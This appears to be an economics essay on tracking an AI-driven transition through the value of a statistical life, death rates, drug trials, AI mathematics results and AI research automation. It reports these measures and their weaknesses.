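Trammell's two-good economy is a useful test of this method, because GDP ends up far higher without good 2 even though people are far better off with it. From one year after the breakthrough to ten years after the slowdown, the utility of a year of life rises about 200-fold with good 2 and 37-fold without it. Exact data on the value of a statistical life (VSL) and interest rates would be enough to calculate both figures, and so to rank the two economies correctly.

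### Eighty-four years of American data

For the VSL from 1940 to 1980, Trammell and Jones used estimates for each decade from census wage data, which they linked to the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2024, $13.7 million. Their interest rate is the return on Treasury bills (short-term US government debt) plus one percentage point. They add the point because investors accept a lower return on Treasury bills, which are safe and easy to sell. Time preference is 1% a year throughout.

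| Period | VSL growth | Interest rate | Growth of lifetime utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 10.6% | 1.5% | 10.1% |
| 1950–1960 | 3.2% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| 1960–1970 | 11.5% | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| 1970–1980 | 9.6% | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4% | 4.9% | −0.5% |
| 1940–2024 | 6.0% | 4.7% | 2.3% |

Growth of 2.3% a year for 84 years multiplies lifetime utility by 6.9. An alternative series, which assumes the VSL has risen in proportion to income, gives a factor of 5.1.

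The usual method is to choose a utility function and apply it to real consumption. Trammell and Jones use the logarithm of yearly consumption in thousands of dollars, so a life on $1,000 a year is barely worth living. By this measure, a year of life is 1.9 times as good as it was in 1940, or 2.4 times after allowing for longer lives.

A fixed function of this kind would show only a small welfare gain from an AI boom. If someone who spends $60,000 a year becomes ten times as rich, their welfare rises by only 56%, because log 600 is 6.4 and log 60 is 4.1. The VSL isn't limited in this way, since new goods can keep raising the value of being alive after people have had enough of the old ones.

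These results come from March 2026 slides that Trammell and Jones marked as preliminary. The abstract of their working paper keeps the main comparison, a more than fivefold rise against roughly a doubling, and gives the lower of the two estimates first. According to Faster, Please!, they call the calculation "just suggestive" in the text.

### How much depends on the interest rate

An error of one percentage point a year, continued for 84 years, changes the answer by a factor of 2.3. Here is lifetime utility in 2024, as a multiple of its 1940 level, for different interest rates:

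| Interest rate | VSL from wage studies | VSL tied to income |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury bill rate | 16.1 | 11.9 |
| Plus 1 point (baseline) | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| Plus 2 points | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Plus 3 points | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Plus 4 points | 0.6 | 0.4 |

(The last two wage-study figures extend the slides' arithmetic.) According to the working paper's abstract, a rate 4 points above the Treasury bill rate would mean lifetime utility had fallen by more than half. The baseline is already 1 point above the Treasury bill rate, so adding only 3 points would turn a fivefold gain into a loss.

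Time preference matters just as much, and it can't be read from a market price. In the earlier version, Trammell used the plain Treasury bill rate and got a 6.7-fold rise with zero time preference and a 36-fold rise with a time preference of 2%. The 6.7 is close to the baseline 6.9 because the formula uses only the gap between *ρ* and *i*, which doesn't change when both increase by a point.

Risk makes it harder to choose the right interest rate. Shares have long paid much more than safe bonds, and standard theory can explain this only if marginal utility varies greatly from year to year. Economists call this the equity premium puzzle. Trammell and Jones acknowledge that taking the finance estimates at face value can make measured utility growth negative, and in March they were still working on the problem.

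Trammell's best defence is a stress test for 1940 to 1980. It assumes people could have bought a perfectly safe asset that doubled their money every decade, a return of about 7% a year, far more than Treasury bills paid. Even then, with time preference at zero, the wage-study figures imply that lifetime utility rose by 61%, compared with 46% by the usual method. This supports the direction of the result for those four decades, but doesn't help with the years since 1980.

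Dropping the baseline's assumption about annuities moves the estimate the other way. An annuity pays its owner an income until death, and the baseline assumes that savers can buy one at a fair price, with a return that compensates for the chance of dying before they spend the money. Many people can't, so they have a reason to save less than the baseline assumes. Without annuities, the formula has to add the mortality rate, roughly one percentage point a year, and the rise since 1940 becomes 17.3-fold using the wage studies or 12.8-fold using the income series.

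### The trouble with the VSL series

The decade estimates come from Costa and Kahn (2002), *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980*. They matched men's wages in five censuses to the fatal accident rate in each man's industry, controlling for age, education, race, state and other factors. Among men aged 18 to 30 with some high school education, one extra death per million hours worked went with $1.00 more an hour in 1940 and $5.35 more in 1980 (in 1990 dollars). Over a million hours, that is about $1 million per death in 1940 and $5.35 million in 1980.

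The estimates are rough. The 1980 figure has a standard error of $1.74. If the standard errors are right, the growth rate of the VSL over the 40 years could be about two points a year higher or lower than the central estimate. The 1960 figure isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. If it is too low, that alone would make the 1950s (1.1% a year in the table above) look worse than they were and the 1960s (7.4%) look better. Averaging the two decades is safer and gives a little over 4%.

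Costa and Kahn think their series probably understates how fast the VSL rose. One reason is that they couldn't separate the pay for fatal risk from the pay for the risk of nonfatal injury, which was also higher in 1940.

Costa and Kahn's series stops in 1980 because the Bureau of Labor Statistics later changed how it collected data on workplace deaths. The 1980–2024 row therefore compares a wage study of young men with a government figure for everyone, and in the earlier version Trammell doubted that much could be learned from this. If a study like Costa and Kahn's would have found a VSL above about $17 million in 2024, lifetime utility has risen since 1980 rather than fallen. They projected a VSL for 2000 of $8.5 million to $12.1 million in 2002 dollars, or about $15 million to $21 million at 2024 prices. The fall of 0.5% a year is probably not real, but the data can't rule it out.

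Government figures also have problems. Conversable Economist's *Value of a Statistical Life VSL Time for an Update* (2023) argues for replacing the original 22 studies, all from before 1991. Payson, Dwyer and Payson's *The True Value of, the Value of a Statistical Life (VSL)* (2026) objects to the practice of taking the median of studies that disagree widely, because it makes the result look far more settled than it is.

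The income-based series avoids the gap after 1980, but it has a serious drawback because its estimate of welfare growth uses no data on what people paid to avoid death. If the VSL always grows as fast as income, the growth of lifetime utility equals income growth plus time preference minus the interest rate. In the slides' data, income grew about 5.6% a year in current dollars, so lifetime utility grew 5.6 + 1 − 4.7, or 1.9% a year.

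Letting the VSL grow faster or slower than income doesn't fix this. Lifetime utility has risen about 21-fold since 1940 if the VSL rises 1.3% for every 1% rise in income, but hardly at all if it rises 0.7%. A difference that large makes sense only if the calculation uses income in current dollars, so inflation affects the answer again.

### Other reasons to fear death more

The value of a statistical life (VSL) measures how much better people think it is to be alive than dead, and this can change without life getting better. Trammell suggests that people may have stopped believing in heaven, or come to care more about staying alive for the sake of others. They may also have misjudged risks. If coal miners once thought mining was safer than it is and later learned the truth, they would ask for more pay for the danger even if their lives were no better.

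Another possibility is that the interest rate was a poor guide because the marginal utility of spending kept falling faster than savers expected. People who lived through the Great Depression might have saved for a disaster that never came. Their saving would have kept interest rates low, and the formula would produce a large estimated gain in well-being because of those low rates.

The results make Trammell slightly more inclined to believe all of these explanations, and also that the VSL has grown more slowly, and utility faster, than economists think. The gap between the two methods is so large that no single explanation seems likely to account for it.

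### A transition with interest at 8%

Suppose AI pushes interest rates up to 8% because people expect to be much richer soon and would rather borrow than save. If they discount future utility by 1% a year, the marginal utility of spending should fall about 7% a year, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) has to grow more than 7% a year for measured welfare to rise. Starting from $13.7 million, the VSL would have to pass $14.7 million after a year and double within about ten years.

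If the VSL kept growing at its 1980–2024 rate of 3.4%, the formula would show lifetime utility falling 3.6% a year at the start of a boom. The formula's reasoning is sound. If a dollar will matter much less next year, people should become willing to give up many more dollars for safety, and if they don't, they must expect less from life. But official figures would probably not record the change in willingness to pay in time, because between new studies the Department of Transportation updates its VSL in line with prices and real wages, so the figure follows measured income.

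With an income-based VSL, the formula could miss an explosion completely. In the simplest model of saving, where 1% more spending cuts marginal utility by 1%, the interest rate equals spending growth plus time preference. If income and spending both grow 30% a year and time preference is 1%, the interest rate is 31%. The VSL also grows 30%, so the formula gives lifetime utility growth of 30 + 1 − 31, which is zero, as it would be at any growth rate.

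Even with a perfect VSL, surprises cause errors in the estimate, because interest rates reflect only how savers *expected* marginal utility to change. Trammell points out that these errors don't bias the estimate if people's expectations are right on average. That is somewhat reassuring over 84 years, but less so for an AI transition, which would be a single, very large surprise.

New goods could produce a surprise of this kind. Suppose a year of life gives someone 100 units of utility and the last $1,000 they spend adds 0.5, so a year of life is worth $200,000 to them. Then unexpected AI products arrive. A year of life now gives 120 units, and the last $1,000 adds 1 because there are better things to buy. The value of a year of life falls to $120,000 even though the person is 20% better off. Trammell raises the possibility that new goods could lower the VSL in this way. If people had expected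 the products, they would have saved for them, interest rates would have been lower, and the formula would have given the right answer.

### Could the VSL move before GDP?

In principle, the value of a statistical life (VSL) could rise before GDP does, because it depends on someone's whole expected future, while GDP depends only on current production. Suppose someone expects 40 more years of life, each worth 1 unit of utility, and ignore time preference. They then hear convincing news that AI will make every year after the next ten worth 1.5. Their remaining lifetime utility rises from 40 to 55, or 37.5%. If their spending hasn't changed yet, their VSL also rises 37.5%, while GDP is unchanged.

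Longer life expectancy has the same effect. In Costa and Kahn's model, young workers who are less likely to die of disease, or who expect a better retirement, want more money to risk their lives at work. So a credible promise of better medicine should raise the VSL before it changes death rates. Fear of an early death should lower it. For example, if the same person came to believe there was a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone in ten years, their remaining utility would drop from 40 to 37.

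The VSL would therefore respond to bad transitions as well as good ones, which GDP might not. It would also respond to hype, because workers would ask for the same danger money whether the forecast they believed was right or wrong. A jump in the VSL would show that expectations had changed, not that a transition had begun.

At present nobody could detect the jump. To distinguish a 37.5% rise between two years from no change, each year's estimate would need a standard error of about 11%. Costa and Kahn's estimate for 1980 had a standard error of 32%, with data on more than 55,000 men. Adding more men from the same industries wouldn't help much, because the method compares industries, and Costa and Kahn had accident data for only 110.

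Repeated surveys look more promising. Some VSL studies already ask people how much they would pay to lower their chance of dying from heart disease, cancer or a car crash by the age of 70, as Conversable Economist describes. The answers are hypothetical and such surveys are controversial, but asking people of the same ages the same question every three months would at least show changes consistently. The level of time preference wouldn't matter for spotting an acceleration either, because a rise in the growth of lifetime utility from 2% to 10% looks the same whether *ρ* is always 1% or always 2%.

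In August 2026 Trammell recommended "some improvement" of this measure for tracking how well off people are. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) calls it a useful exercise that is unlikely to displace GDP soon. For now that seems right, because the VSL series behind it has no values between 1980 and 2024, whereas interest rates are available every day.

AI could also make the wage method harder to use. The method depends on people doing dangerous jobs for extra pay, and machines may take over much of the work in mines and on building sites. With fewer people in such jobs, their wages would be a weaker guide to what everyone else would pay to avoid death.

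## Death rates and life expectancy

It is hard to estimate how much people would pay to avoid death, but governments count deaths. If AI led to much better medicine, death rates would fall at every age, even if the new treatments added little to GDP. A pill that gives a retired person ten more years may sell for a few dollars and add only that amount to GDP.

Death rates can be measured without a price index, a survey or assumptions about people's tastes. Their main weakness as an early indicator is that new medicines take a long time to reach patients.

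### One year's death rates as a lifetime

An age-specific death rate is the number of people of a given age who die in a year, divided by the number alive at that age. Period life expectancy combines these rates into one figure. Our World in Data's *Period versus cohort measures* (2023) explains the method with 1,000 imaginary infants. If 5 in every 1,000 infants died that year, 995 would reach their first birthday. The same year's death rate for one-year-olds determines how many of the 995 would reach their second, and so on until nobody is left. The average age at death in this group is the period life expectancy.

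Period life expectancy for 2024 assumes that when a baby born that year turns 60, in 2084, medicine will be no better than it was in 2024, so it is not a forecast. Even if people knew for certain that a cancer cure would arrive in 2035, the figure would not change until the cure arrived, whereas the value of a statistical life (VSL) should respond at once.

Deaths at young ages lower life expectancy the most. In *United States Life Tables, 2024*, Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera (2026) calculate that an American aged 35 can expect 45.6 more years and one aged 85 can expect 6.7. One death at 35 therefore lowers life expectancy about as much as seven deaths at 85. Overdoses kill many people in their thirties and forties, so a change in the supply of street drugs can affect life expectancy more than a new heart treatment. Epidemics also have a large effect, because the method assumes that the year's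 death rates will continue throughout everyone's life.

### The normal rate of progress

World life expectancy was 73.3 years in 2024, up 8.4 years from 1995, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024). That is a gain of about 0.3 years annually. The UN expects life expectancy to rise about half as fast over the next three decades, reaching 77.4 years by 2054.

Changes in life expectancy over a few years can mislead, as the pandemic shows. World life expectancy fell from 72.6 years in 2019 to 70.9 at the height of the pandemic, according to UN figures quoted by Independent Australia. It has since recovered to 73.3, a gain of only 0.7 years since 2019, which is about half the normal pace. Measured from the low point, the gain is 2.4 years and looks like a medical revolution. The fair comparison is with the earlier peak, as it is for GDP after a crash.

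In the United States, life expectancy rose from 78.4 years in 2023 to a record 79.0 in 2024. Arias and colleagues attribute 45.3% of the improvement to fewer deaths from unintentional injuries, a category that includes most overdoses, and 10.8% to fewer COVID-19 deaths. Fewer deaths from heart disease and cancer, which better drugs might be expected to reduce, together contributed 15.5%, or about a tenth of a year.

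The provisional figures for 2025 look even better. Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026), in *Mortality in the United States*, put the death rate at 689.2 per 100,000 people, 4.6% lower than in 2024 and the lowest on record. This rate is age-adjusted, meaning that it holds the mix of ages in the population fixed. Three of the age groups behind it are:

| Age | Deaths, 2024 | Deaths, 2025 | Rate per 100,000, 2024 | Rate per 100,000, 2025 | Change in rate |
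|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–34 | 57,827 | 51,738 | 124.5 | 111.1 | −10.8% |
| 65–74 | 628,416 | 639,457 | 1,772.9 | 1,743.0 | −1.7% |
| 85 and older | 890,240 | 900,375 | 13,834.0 | 12,787.5 | −7.6% |

The last row shows that the death rate for people over 85 fell sharply in 2025 even though more of them died, because the estimated number of people that age rose from about 6.4 million to 7.0 million in a year. Ahmad and colleagues warn that the Census Bureau changed its method of estimating the population between the two years, and that probably explains much of the 9% jump. The over-85s account for about half of the fall in the overall death rate. If their number really grew by 3%, the overall rate fell by about 2.9%, not 4.6%.

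Even without this problem, most of the recent improvement is recovery from the pandemic. The US death rate has fallen 22% since 2021 but is only about 4% lower than in 2019, according to the Colorado broadcaster KRDO.

### From a discovery to fewer deaths

A new drug starts with a target, usually a protein that helps cause the disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, and test it in cells and animals. Phase I trials check its safety in a few dozen people, and Phase II trials look for signs that it works in perhaps a few hundred patients. In Phase III, hundreds or thousands of patients get either the drug or an alternative such as a placebo. A regulator reviews the results, and then doctors have to start prescribing the drug and someone has to pay for it. The process usually takes more than ten years, and about nine in ten drugs that enter Phase I never reach the market.

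So far, AI has mainly shortened the work that comes before clinical trials. Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that uses AI to find targets and design molecules, reports choosing a drug candidate in 12 to 18 months on average, compared with 2.5 to 4 years by traditional methods. Even if AI cut this stage to a day, new drugs would still have to go through trials.

One successful drug would also be hard to see in national figures. Saving 10,000 Americans a year who would otherwise have died at 75 would delay 0.3% of the country's 3.1 million annual deaths. If each of them lived another 12.5 years, as a typical 75-year-old does, life expectancy would rise by about 0.04 years, or two weeks.

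A large enough wave of new drugs would show up in life expectancy. In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2011) cites the economist Frank Lichtenberg's estimate that new drugs accounted for perhaps 40% of the rise in life expectancy between 1986 and 2000. If that share still holds, new drugs account for about 0.12 of the 0.3 years that world life expectancy gains each year. Ten times that benefit would raise the annual gain to about 1.4 years, far above the normal rate. The real gain would probably be smaller, because someone who survives cancer at 80 may die of heart disease at 83.

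Some ways of reducing deaths are faster. Companies developed COVID-19 vaccines in under a year by running trial stages in parallel while the disease was spreading fast. Driverless cars don't need clinical trials. Road crashes kill about 40,000 Americans a year, many of them young, and preventing all those deaths would add roughly half a year to life expectancy.

### Where drugs designed with AI stand

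Rentosertib, Insilico's lead drug, is probably the clearest example, because the company used AI both to find its target and to design the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that typically kills people within two to four years of diagnosis. In a Phase IIa trial, 71 patients in China took a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20.3 in the placebo group. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) also reported that side effects were about as common in every group.

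This is encouraging, but four groups of about 18 people are too small to settle much. In July 2026, Insilico announced a Phase III trial with 320 patients and 52 weeks of treatment. If recruitment takes a year, and analysis and review take another, patients in China might be able to buy the drug in 2029. This path is shorter than usual because Insilico skipped the larger Phase IIb trial that would normally come next, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. None of the company's other drugs has reached Phase III. Insilico has chosen 31 candidates in all. Regulators have cleared 13 of them for human trials, and 8 are in Phase I.

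Zasocitinib, Takeda's psoriasis pill, is further along. Nimbus discovered it using Schrödinger's software, which relies heavily on physics simulations, so it's debatable whether it counts as an AI drug. In its two main Phase III trials, more than half of patients saw their symptoms improve by 90%, and about 30% had completely clear skin (Fierce Biotech, *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data*, 2026). It also beat a rival pill, Bristol Myers Squibb's Sotyktu, in a direct comparison (Gardner, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*, 2026). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should decide on it by mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026).

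Approval of the psoriasis drug would be a milestone for computational drug design, but it would hardly change death rates, because psoriasis rarely kills. Much of medicine likewise improves people's lives without extending them much. A transition that ended chronic pain, blindness and depression might be one of the best things that ever happened to people, but it would barely change life expectancy.

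### What shorter trials would change

Clinical trials could get faster if regulators relied more on surrogate endpoints, which are measurements such as lung capacity or tumour size that stand in for the outcome patients care about.

Rentosertib's Phase III trial shows why researchers use stand-ins for survival, such as lung capacity. Suppose 160 patients get the drug, 160 get a placebo, and half of untreated patients die within three years. About 33 of the placebo group would die during the trial. A drug that cut the death rate by a quarter would reduce this to about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Proving that the drug saves lives would take a longer or much larger trial, whereas a change in lung capacity can show up within weeks.

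The FDA already approves some drugs for serious diseases based on surrogate endpoints and requires companies to confirm the benefit afterwards. If AI became good at identifying which surrogates predict real benefit, regulators might approve many more drugs this way, and deaths could start falling years earlier. But approvals would become weaker evidence that deaths will fall, since drugs sometimes improve a surrogate without improving survival.

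### What longer life adds to welfare

In 2016 Charles Jones and Peter Klenow published an index that combines life expectancy with consumption, leisure and inequality. It asks what fraction of American consumption would leave someone in the United States as well off as they would be living in another country, facing that country's death rates. Leaving out leisure and inequality, they assume that lifetime utility is

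life expectancy × *u*, where *u* = a constant + log(consumption)

If consumption rises 1%, *u* rises by 0.01. If life expectancy rises 1%, people get 1% more years, each worth *u*, which is equivalent to raising every year's utility by 0.01 × *u*. So for small changes

growth of welfare = growth of consumption + *u* × growth of life expectancy

Jones and Klenow use the value of a statistical life (VSL) to estimate that *u* is roughly 5 for the average American. Living 1% longer is therefore worth about as much as consuming 5% more.

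In the mid-2000s, France's income per person was 67% of the American level, but Jones and Klenow put its welfare at 92%. About half of the difference between those two figures comes from life expectancy, which was around 80 years in France and 77 or 78 in the United States. More leisure and less inequality also raised France's welfare figure, while consuming a smaller share of income lowered it.

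US life expectancy rose by 0.6 years in 2024, or 0.77%, which is equivalent to a 3.8% rise in consumption under the same formula. Fewer accidental deaths, including drug overdoses, contributed at least 1.7 percentage points of that, nearly as much as output per person grows in a normal year. An index this sensitive to overdoses would need careful handling before anyone used it to detect an AI transition.

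Explosive growth in welfare would be hard to reach through medicine. Life expectancy would have to rise by about four years in a single year for longer life alone to raise welfare by 30%. Curing all cancer, which causes a fifth of American deaths, mostly among older people, would add roughly three years.

In 2006 Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel estimated that the gains in life expectancy since 1900 were worth more than $1.2 million to the typical American in 2000. Nordhaus found that the rise in life expectancy over the twentieth century was worth about as much to Americans as all the growth in their other consumption.

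The value of longer life could also grow faster than consumption. In Jones's 2011 model, as people get richer, the benefit of extra consumption shrinks so quickly that they prefer to spend more on staying alive. With one version of his utility function, if a year of life is worth 5 times a year's consumption now, it is worth 11 times once consumption has doubled. Researchers then shift toward life-saving technology, and in a fuller version of the model, this shift might slow consumption growth from 4% to 1% a year. A rich society with powerful AI might make the same choice, and its progress would then appear much more in death rates than in consumption.

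### Would deaths move before GDP?

Death rates probably won't show the transition before GDP does if AI's first large effects are on office work and software, because those effects don't have to wait for clinical trials. Death rates are more useful if GDP never shows the transition at all. If measured growth stayed at 2% while world life expectancy rose by a year every year, from a level already above its previous peak, it would be very hard to argue that nothing unusual was happening.

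The data are good enough for this. US officials typically publish final death statistics about 11 months after the end of the year, and provisional figures much sooner. Most countries publish life expectancy, and a large fall in deaths would be difficult to fake. But estimates differ. The Global Burden of Disease study put world life expectancy in 2023 at 76.3 years for women and 71.5 for men, according to Daily Sabah's *Global life expectancy returns to pre-Covid levels, new research shows*. The average, 73.9, is 0.6 years above the UN's figure for 2024, a gap equal to about two years of normal progress.

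A harmful transition would lower life expectancy, for example if AI helped someone release a dangerous pathogen or made wars deadlier. Life expectancy has collapsed before, during China's Great Leap Forward famine, the HIV epidemic in southern Africa and the genocide in Rwanda. Anyone watching only for a rise would miss such a transition, so it would be better to watch for unusually large moves in either direction. Beneficial and harmful effects could also cancel out, so death rates from specific diseases are more informative than the total death rate. A steep fall in cancer deaths among people aged 55 to 74 would be much easier to connect to new medicines than a rise in life expectancy.

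Trial results would show a change earlier than death rates. Only about 30% of drugs get through Phase II, the stage where most fail. If 60% of AI-designed drugs got through, the difference would be clear after a few dozen trials, several years before the drugs could affect national death rates. Tracking success all the way to approval takes longer and needs more drugs. For example, we would expect about one approval from Insilico's eight Phase I drugs at the usual rate of one in ten, and about two if that rate doubled.

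Drug approvals are the easiest of these to count. The FDA approves about 50 new drugs in a typical year, give or take ten, so 150 in a single year would be an unmistakable change. But a psoriasis pill and a cure for pancreatic cancer each count as one drug, and the total also depends on how many applications the FDA can review and how much evidence it requires.

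## Research output and the automation of research

Drug approvals come years after the research behind them, so counting research results might give an earlier signal. In most economic models of growth, any lasting acceleration also has to start with research, because productivity keeps rising only if people keep finding better ways of doing things.

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares generative AI to the light bulb, the electric dynamo and the microscope, and concludes that it resembles both the dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb made workplaces more productive, but it stopped adding to growth once every workplace had one. The dynamo had a longer effect because it led to other inventions, such as factories laid out in new ways. The microscope made researchers more efficient, which can raise growth for longer still.

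If AI automates research, research output should rise before productivity does, because someone still has to turn each idea into a product. However, ideas are difficult to count.

### Ideas per researcher

Economists often write the production of ideas as a simple product:

growth from new ideas = research productivity × effective number of researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research productivity in several industries. It divides research spending by the wage of skilled workers to get the effective number of researchers, so money spent on machines counts as extra researchers.

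Computer chips are a well-known example of falling research productivity. The density of chips has doubled about every two years, which is growth of about 35% a year. Keeping that up now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity, measured as growth per researcher, has fallen by a factor of more than 18. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the decline as 6.8% a year. At that rate, research productivity halves about every ten years, and the industry has to double its research effort each decade to keep chips improving at the same speed.

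Suppose AI multiplied that effort by ten overnight and the effort then stayed at that level. If ten times the effort brings ten times the progress, density would at first grow ten times as fast, but the industry would also use up the easier ideas faster. If each doubling of density lowered research productivity as much as it has in the past, growth would return to its old rate after about 13 years. AI that kept improving would add to the effort every year, and growth might never slow.

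The formula needs a measure of output, which is available for chips but not for most research. For the whole economy, the usual measure is total factor productivity, but economists calculate it from GDP, so the indicator would depend on the statistic it is supposed to precede.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics has no equivalent of chip density, but it does have famous unsolved problems, and in 2026 AI solved several of them.

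In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the maximum grew only slightly faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the result, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026).

By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when polynomial maps can be inverted, is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

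The Millennium Prize Problems are seven math problems, each with a $1 million prize. Early in the year, Epoch AI asked the mathematician Daniel Litt whether AI could ever solve one. In September, OpenAI announced that its model had solved one by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Only one of the seven had been solved before, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

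The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about how prime numbers are distributed, is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that Claude tried and failed to settle it but made progress on a related problem. The hypothesis is that all of the infinitely many nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them, and Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2%.

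On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis made with Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Volunteers had certified it by the next day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved in the code is exactly Mathlib's statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

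Outsiders could check this without trusting Anthropic, agreeing on a price index or waiting for a revision, which few economic statistics allow.

The speed of these results surprised professional AI forecasters. Benjamin Todd, who had been more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September (*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, October 2026). Forecasts for 2025 were much closer. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast for the end of that year was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%, so models passed Todd's figure a year early.

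### What GDP recorded

Almost none of this showed up in GDP. A proof has no price, and national accounts value a company's in-house research at cost. Claude's August result took 31 million tokens and 60 sub-agents (copies of the model working on parts of the problem), according to 0dev's *Anthropic's Unreleased Claude Model Achieves Breakthrough on Riemann Hypothesis*. At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, those tokens would cost $775. If a mathematician earning $150,000 a year had needed three years to get the same result, the accounts would have recorded $450,000 of research. Cheaper research can therefore lower measured investment even when it produces the same ideas.

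In this case the statisticians missed little economic value. Many mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis and had proved theorems that assumed it. A certified proof makes those theorems secure but does not make factories more productive. The new ideas in the proof may be useful, but so far hardly anyone understands them. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge released no paper for people to read. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

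The mathematics results are better evidence of what AI can do than of its practical benefits so far. Mathematics is close to the ideal subject for AI because a computer can check the answer and the work needs no laboratory or drug trial. AI should therefore speed up mathematics first, perhaps many years before biology or engineering. Progress in mathematics is an early but narrow signal, because a revolution there followed by ordinary progress elsewhere would not be a transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

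### Twice as many papers

Paper counts would cover every field, but AI has made papers much easier to write. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before journal review, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026. Its announcement *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026) says that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years. If the average paper were still worth as much as before, research output would be growing about 41% a year, which few researchers would believe. Moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

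On October 1 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, calling this a stopgap. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, a record at the time, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026). The cap makes the series unreliable as an indicator, because from October the count depends partly on arXiv's rules.

Citation counts, which are used to separate good papers from bad ones, also inflate as the number of papers grows. Suppose researchers post 20,000 papers a month and each paper cites 40 others, for a total of 800,000 citations. If the number of papers doubles, so does the number of citations, and older papers look twice as influential although nothing about them has changed. Papers also take years to collect most of their citations.

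Patents have to pass an examiner, and Baily and colleagues use them as one sign that AI is helping people invent. But patent offices usually keep applications secret for 18 months, and AI makes applications easier to draft. A patent that mentions AI may also describe a new use of AI rather than an invention that AI helped to make.

Lists of solved problems are concrete but hard to interpret as a measure of progress. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes a system that solved 9 open problems from Erdős's collection and proved 44 other open conjectures, all checked in Lean. But a problem can stay open for decades because it is hard or because nobody tried it, and AI companies choose which successes to announce. A simple count also gives the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most from a single prompt, 377 times the weight of one proof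 that Alpöge spent months guiding Claude to.

Recording failures as well can reduce this problem. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that a team tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. The system slightly improved on the best known solutions to 23, matched them on 36 and fell short on 8. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians involved, said an expert might have got any one of these results in a few months. At three months each, the 23 improvements together would have taken one expert nearly six years.

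Epoch AI's newer benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, tests models on unsolved problems that mathematicians consider meaningful. A score on a fixed list like this is harder to inflate than a running total of solved problems, because no one can add easy problems later.

### How much of AI research machines do

Automation matters most to forecasters in AI research, because better AI could speed up the work of making better AI. Companies also publish more figures about themselves in this field than in any other.

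The most quoted figure is the share of new code that AI writes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all put it at 75% or more. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's figure was 50% at the start of 2026.

AI can write a high share of the code without making research much faster. If researchers spend 40% of their time writing code and AI cuts that to zero, they work at most 1.67 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.6). AI also lets people produce a lot of code that nobody would have paid a person to write. For this reason, a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, includes a guess that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive. At Anthropic, reviewing the code has become the bottleneck, according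 to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, and that AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised and approved the result.

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) measures how much OpenAI's researchers use AI agents. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year. Simon Willison, a software developer, read OpenAI's chart as showing about $50 a day in April and $150 in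 June.

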